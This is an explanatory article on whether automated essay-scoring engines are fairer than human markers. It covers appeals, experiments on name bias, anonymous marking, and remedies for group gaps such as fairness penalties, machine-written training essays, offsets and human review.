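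Teachers are also much more likely to notice a fault like this one, because a zero on an essay that deserves a six is obvious to anyone who reads it. If an engine instead takes one point off half of the essays by English learners, each mark looks like an ordinary disagreement between markers, and a teacher with three such essays has no reason to suspect a pattern. Finding the pattern requires comparing hundreds of essays, and parents and teachers never see that many. Complaints are therefore a reasonable way to find large faults but a poor way to find bias. Even a successful complaint about a biased mark corrects only one student's mark.

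### Appeals if a machine marked first

In England, where a person has to judge every student's work, a student who doubts a mark can ask for a second human review. In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told a parliamentary committee that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI were the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also said that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got their mark.

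Texas had people re-mark tens of thousands of tests in 2026, so finding reviewers need not be the main difficulty. Deciding what a reviewer should do with the first mark is harder. A reviewer can check whether a human examiner applied the rubric reasonably, but a mark from a prompted model or a neural network may come with no reliable reasons to review. The reviewer could ignore the engine's mark and mark the work again, but students would then have a strong incentive to appeal, especially if marks could only rise.

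A successful appeal may also mean that other students have the same problem. If a human examiner has made a serious mistake, the exam board can check the other scripts that examiner marked. A scoring engine's mistake could affect every answer to that question in the country. After one teacher complained, Massachusetts looked for other cases and made about 1,400 corrections. Texas handles rescoring requests individually. In 2025, scores rose on 70 percent of the disputed third-grade tests, but the published reports described higher scores only for tests that districts had sent in.

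## Whether marking everyone by the same machine is fairer

An engine that makes a mistake can repeat it on every essay in a state. But the same property gives supporters of automation their best argument, because every student then has the same marker. The argument from consistency runs:

1. A human mark depends partly on who does the marking, and it can also depend on who the student seems to be.
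2. An engine applies one rule to every student.
3. Applying one rule to every student is equal treatment.
4. So marking by engine is fairer.

The argument for using one machine is strongest when its defenders admit that engines can be biased. They can then argue that even a biased engine is a better starting point than many well-meaning markers, because its bias is easier to correct. A state can test its one engine on thousands of essays and correct it for everybody at once, whereas a state with 500 markers has to find and correct each marker's habits, and some of the markers leave each year.

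### How much a name changes a human mark

Decades of research show that human marks vary with the marker. The evidence that marks also depend on who the student seems to be is more mixed.

In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, the education researcher David Quinn describes an experiment with 1,549 American teachers. Each teacher read one of two short accounts of a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The accounts were identical except for the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, suggesting a Black writer, or Connor, suggesting a white one. The teachers first used a vague seven-step scale, from far below grade level to far above it. About 35 percent rated the Connor version at grade level or higher, and about 30 percent did so for the Dashawn version.

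The same teachers then marked the account again with a four-level rubric that described how well a writer recounts an event. This time about 37 percent put each version in the top two levels, so the gap disappeared. The rubric may not be the only reason, because every teacher used it second, and it had fewer levels and measured something narrower than the first scale.

A German experiment shows more precisely where a name can affect a mark. Bonefeld and Dickhäuser (2018), in *(Biased) Grading of Students' Performance*, gave 203 trainee teachers a third grader's dictation with either 5 or 30 spelling errors. The writer's name was either Max or Murat, a Turkish name. The trainees counted the errors and gave a grade on the German scale, where about 1 is the best and 6 the worst:

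| | Max | Murat |
|---|---|---|
| Better dictation: errors counted | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Better dictation: grade | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Weaker dictation: errors counted | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Weaker dictation: grade | 3.64 | 4.15 |

The trainees found almost the same number of errors whatever the student's name, but they gave Murat a worse grade for them. The bias arose when they turned the error count into an overall judgment. A printed table that converts errors into grades would have prevented it without any software.

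On the weaker dictation, the gap was larger among trainees who, in a test of quick associations, linked people from migrant families more strongly with success. This is hard to explain as simple prejudice. Bonefeld and Dickhäuser suggest that these trainees expected more of Murat and were disappointed.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether names matter at all. Bischoff, Ejrnæs and Rubin (2021), in *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading*, cite a German and a Swedish study in which teachers gave minority students lower marks, and a Dutch and another Swedish study that found no difference.

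Studies using different methods disagree about whether teachers' marking is biased by gender. According to *Does chubby Can get lower grades than skinny Sophie?*, studies in a dozen countries found that girls get better grades than boys with the same test results. But school grades may also reward homework and behavior, and experiments in which teachers marked essays in Germany and Spain found no gender bias. Reviews also disagree. *Centre assessment grades in 2020* describes one review of 77 studies in which teachers' expectations depended on race and social class but not on gender, and another of 30 studies that found strong evidence of gender bias.

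### Taking the name off the script

If a scoring engine receives only the text of an essay, the student's name can't affect the mark. The same is true when a person marks a script identified only by a number, so automated scoring should be compared with anonymous human marking.

Two universities' records suggest that removing names changes little. Hinton and Higson (2017), in *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking*, analyzed the marks of 30,674 students at a British university that introduced anonymous marking in 2005. The table shows how far Black students' marks were below white students' marks, in percentage points:

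| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written exams | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Coursework | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Oral exams, which were never anonymous | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The gap narrowed most in the oral exams, where examiners could still see the student. Something other than anonymity, such as better teaching or a change in who enrolled, probably explains much of the narrowing.

Bischoff and colleagues studied a statistics exam at Roskilde University in Denmark. In 2018 every page showed the student's name, and in 2019 examiners saw only a number. If examiners had been marking minority students down, the gap in grades between them and other students should have shrunk in 2019. Instead it grew from 2.7 to 3.2 points on a scale that runs from −3 to 12, although this change could easily be due to chance.

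The study could have missed a real bias because it included only 61 minority students in the first year and 74 in the second. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the 2018 results are compatible with a penalty of up to 0.7 of a point, or about 0.17 of a standard deviation, which is more than the usual limit for engines. Examiners also scored the exam's twenty or so short questions separately, which left less room for a general impression than an essay does.

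These studies support only part of the case against human markers. Seeing a student's name can lead markers to give lower marks, mostly by modest amounts and most clearly where the standard is vague. Schools can remove names or add a rubric without buying a scoring engine, but markers can still disagree about quality and react to cues in the writing itself.

### How prejudice gets from markers into an engine

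Training an engine on text alone can remove some human prejudice. Suppose a fifth of students have Turkish names, and markers take 0.3 of a mark off their essays because of the names. Developers train an engine on the essays and the marks but leave out the names. If nothing in the essays distinguishes these students from others whose work is equally good, the engine can't lower their marks alone. It marks everybody 0.06 too low, the average penalty, and the gap between the groups disappears.

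Real essays contain clues to students' groups, and Kwako and Ormerod were able to predict those groups from an engine's internal numbers. If human markers penalised one group, an engine trained on their marks can therefore learn part of that penalty through topics or phrasing more common in that group. Nesbitt and Quesen acknowledge in *Machines Imitating Humans* that comparing an engine with human marks is an inadequate check if the markers were biased.

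Training an engine on another machine's marks doesn't solve the problem. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), the language model that produced marks to train a second engine was harsher than human markers on essays from the PERSUADE collection, and harsher still on those by English learners, students with disabilities and poorer students. Score compression doesn't explain this extra harshness, because it raises low marks and these groups tend to get low marks. The researchers suggest that the model may have followed the rubric more strictly or penalised small errors more heavily.

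### When one rule treats two groups differently

A feature-based engine applies one rule to all students, but a prompted model does so only approximately, because its marks can change between runs. The rule can also change with an upgrade. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* cites research on models that selected students, in which the bias changed in size, and sometimes in direction, between versions. Students who take the same course a year apart may therefore be marked by different rules.

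Applying the same rule to every essay can still give equally good essays different marks. Suppose an engine gives one mark for every 100 words. Essays with a true score of 4 average 400 words in group A but 300 in group B, whose teachers encourage short answers. The engine gives these essays an average mark of 4 in group A and 3 in group B. This violates separation, because length understates the quality of group B's essays.

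"Equal treatment" has two meanings in the argument from consistency. It can mean applying the same procedure to every essay, which the engine guarantees, or giving equally good essays the same marks, which is what students care about and what the conclusion requires. The argument moves from the first meaning to the second without justification.

There is some evidence that the relationship between essay length and human marks differs between groups of writers. Kucia and colleagues report a correlation of .71 in ASAP 2.0, which contains essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, but only .18 in ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. The collections also differ in their tasks and rubrics, so differences between the writers may not fully explain the gap. Even so, an engine that learned how to weight length from ASAP 2.0 would probably give it too much weight when scoring the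 ELLIPSE essays.

A developer could add a mark to every essay from group B. The average marks for equally good work would then match, but two identical 300-word essays would get different marks depending on who wrote them. It would be better to replace length with a feature that means the same thing in both groups, such as whether the essay answers an opposing argument. The same rule would then apply to every student.

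In defence of automation, human markers also reward length, and on ASAP 2.0 the best model relied on length less than people did. But markers differ in how much weight they give it, so a concise writer who gets a harsh marker on one essay may get a more sympathetic one on the next. An engine applies the same preference to every essay, so the error doesn't average out, as the example with ten tasks showed.

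### Penalizing group gaps during training

Developers can also keep a single rule but choose one that produces smaller gaps. Johnson and McCaffrey, in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's collection, tried this on the reading question where their engine had rewarded students for repeating the question's words. Their method has four steps:

1. As before, the engine's mark is a weighted sum of features, the letter pairs in the answer.
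2. For each feature, a regression estimates how much more often each group uses it than a reference group does, among students with the same true score.
3. Multiplying these differences by the feature weights and adding them up gives each group's gap in marks. If one group uses "tw" in 20 percent more of its answers, in percentage points, and "tw" has a weight of 0.5, this feature adds 0.1 to the group's gap.
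4. The software then chooses the weights that make the following total as small as possible.

Leaving out constant factors, the total is:

Σ (human mark − machine mark)² + λ × Σ (group's gap − average gap)² + η × Σ |weight|

The first part measures error, the second measures unfairness, and the last limits the engine's use of features that contribute little. The number λ sets how much weight unfairness gets. At 0, group gaps have no weight, and raising λ reduces them but makes the engine less accurate.

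A simplified example with one feature shows the trade-off between accuracy and the group gap. Suppose the most accurate weight is 1, a weight of a adds (a − 1)² to the error, and the group gap is 0.2a. Without a penalty, the gap is 0.20. With λ at 25, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the gap to 0.10 and adds 0.25 to the error. With λ at 100, the weight falls to 0.2 and the gap to 0.04, but the added error rises to 0.64. Raising λ from 25 to 100 therefore reduces the gap by less than raising it from 0 to 25 did, and adds more error.

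Johnson and McCaffrey tried nine values of the penalty weight λ, from 1 to 100 million. Up to 10,000, the penalty made little difference, and the typical group gap stayed at about 0.11 of a standard deviation. The gap fell sharply between 10,000 and 1 million, and by 10 million most of the unfairness was gone. Accuracy also fell, with the proportional reduction in mean squared error going from .62 without a penalty to about .60 at a λ of 1 million, the setting they favor.

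They consider .60 so low that it might be best not to use the engine for this question, or to look for different features. But the engine was unsuitable even without the penalty, because its accuracy was already below the .70 minimum that ETS suggests. The penalty reduced accuracy by only about .02, a loss that could be worth accepting for an engine that starts well above the minimum.

The method also has an advantage over adding marks for one group, because the developers need to know students' groups only during training and the finished engine uses the same weights for everyone.

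Johnson and McCaffrey nevertheless warn that removing gaps between language groups could open gaps between boys and girls, because the new weights in their remedy affect every student. Developers could penalize both sets of gaps, but each added penalty limits how closely the software can fit the marks.

The software also doesn't account for what the features mean, so it may reduce the weight of a relevant feature simply because one group uses it more. If repeating the question's words helps students set out an argument, giving those words less weight could hurt students who argue well.

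Their last objection is that the remedy can bring some groups' average machine marks closer to their human marks while moving other groups' averages further away, so that "one group is penalized to support another". This is more serious if the lost marks were deserved. Taking away the tenth of a mark that Asian students had gained on this question seems reasonable. But the new weights could also lower the mark of an Asian student who never repeated the question's words and so gained nothing from that habit.

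### Adding essays that a machine wrote

Another remedy is to give the engine more work by groups that are rare in its training data. Guo and colleagues found distorted gaps for English learners only when the training samples were small, so extra data might help in such cases. But real essays are expensive to collect, so researchers at ETS tested whether language models could write substitutes.

Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, started with 10,875 PERSUADE essays, 47 percent of them by white students. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays at a time, all by students of the same race or ethnicity and with the same mark. Each model had to guess the writers' race or ethnicity and then write new essays in the same style that would deserve that mark.

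The guesses were right only about a third of the time. GPT-4 tended to guess Asian and GPT-4o white, regardless of the essay. The researchers divided the new essays according to whether the guess was right, left out those based on white students' work, and trained a small language model on each enlarged set.

This table shows the standardized mean differences on 2,000 other essays. A positive number means that the engine marked higher than people did. The last row is not from the study, and simply subtracts 0.15, the original engine's overall error, from each figure in the first row:

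| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' essays only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| With GPT-4o essays, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
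| With GPT-4o essays, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Students' essays only, minus 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Badola and colleagues conclude that the added essays can help reduce bias. The essays made the engine's marks less generous for every group, including white students, for whom the researchers had added none. But the differences between groups did not shrink, and with GPT-4o's essays they roughly doubled. Subtracting the same amount from every mark would have worked at least as well.

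The experiment was also a weak test of the remedy, because the original engine already treated the groups almost alike. Only 98 of the 2,000 test essays were by Asian students, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Adding the essays barely changed agreement with human markers, with a quadratic weighted kappa of .826 before and between .825 and .833 afterwards.

### One correction for everyone

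Kucia and colleagues recommend adjusting every mark by the engine's average error on a small human-marked sample, but they do not test this correction or report results by student group.

A single offset can't remove a group gap. Call the offset c, and write M̄ and H̄ for a group's average machine and human marks. After the correction, the gap between groups A and B is:

(M̄_A + c − H̄_A) − (M̄_B + c − H̄_B)

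Adding the same correction to every score doesn't change the gap between the groups. The hypothetical engine that took an average of half a point off group B's essays had an overall error of −0.05. After a correction of +0.05, group A gets 0.05 points too much on average, and group B still gets 0.45 too little.

It also takes far more essays to measure how harsh a model is than to detect that it is harsh. For Kucia and colleagues' best model on ASAP 2.0, the published figures imply that the difference between machine and human marks had a standard deviation of about 0.86. With that much variation, a school would need about 280 human-marked essays to estimate the average difference to within 0.1 of a mark, and about 280 from each group to estimate it that closely for every group.

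A school could use those group estimates to set a different offset for each group, but identical essays from different groups would then get different marks. The estimates are more useful for deciding whether the engine needs different features or training.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

As in Texas, most testing programs that use scoring engines send answers the engine scores with low confidence to human markers, according to Nesbitt and Quesen. This reduces group bias only if the engine's confidence tends to be low for the answers it marks incorrectly.

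Suppose the program sends a quarter of all answers to unbiased human markers. If it chooses them at random, group B's average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.375. If it chooses the answers the engine scored with the lowest confidence, the loss disappears when these include every answer the engine marked too low, but stays at 0.50 when they include none of them. The last case is quite possible, because an engine can apply an unfair rule and still assign high confidence to the score.

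Human review can also affect groups differently. If an engine often handles English learners' phrasing poorly, more of their work will go to human markers. These students may benefit from a reader who understands what they meant, but their marks will also depend more on which person marks their work, so the program no longer applies one rule to everybody.

A person can also mark first and the software second. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares an instructor's marks with GPT's on 70 handwritten exams, each with six essay questions. The researchers propose using disagreements between the two to find inconsistent human marks. This could catch a tired instructor's slip, but not a mistake that the instructor and GPT both make.

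A teacher's bias might also change once she sees a machine's suggestion. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered an experiment that assigns names at random to identical student work and measures the gap in teachers' marks. Its results should help show whether AI tools widen or narrow that gap.

### Human, machine and combined marking compared

The main arrangements have different weaknesses:

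| Who marks | Consistency | Group bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who sees the name and uses a vague scale | Low | Names sometimes lower marks | High |
| A person with a rubric and no name | Better, but markers still disagree | Little sign of name bias, though cues in the writing remain | High |
| An engine alone | High if the version and settings stay the same | Any gap recurs on every similar task | Low for each essay |
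| An engine, with people marking doubtful answers | High for most students | Falls only where the engine is unsure of its biased marks | In between |
| A person, with an engine as a check | Fewer slips | Errors that both make remain | Highest |

Automation's clearest advantage is consistency. The evidence doesn't show that scoring engines have less group bias than anonymous human marking with a good rubric, and hardly any studies compare the two directly. The strongest argument for automation is that an engine's bias is easier to measure and correct, but this helps students only if somebody measures it.

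Most of the time spent on human marking goes on reading. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each has to read or write 85,000 words. If the instructor still reads every essay and software only drafts the feedback, the software takes over just 10,000 of those words, although words take longer to write than to read. Most of the saving comes from not reading the essays, so much of it is lost if a person still reads them all.

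Testing for bias adds work, and the amount depends more on the number of questions and groups than on the number of students. With five groups and 280 essays from each, people would have to mark 1,400 essays for every question. For a state that tests hundreds of thousands of students, this is a small fraction of the work the engine saves. A school with 200 students would do less work if its teachers marked all the essays themselves.
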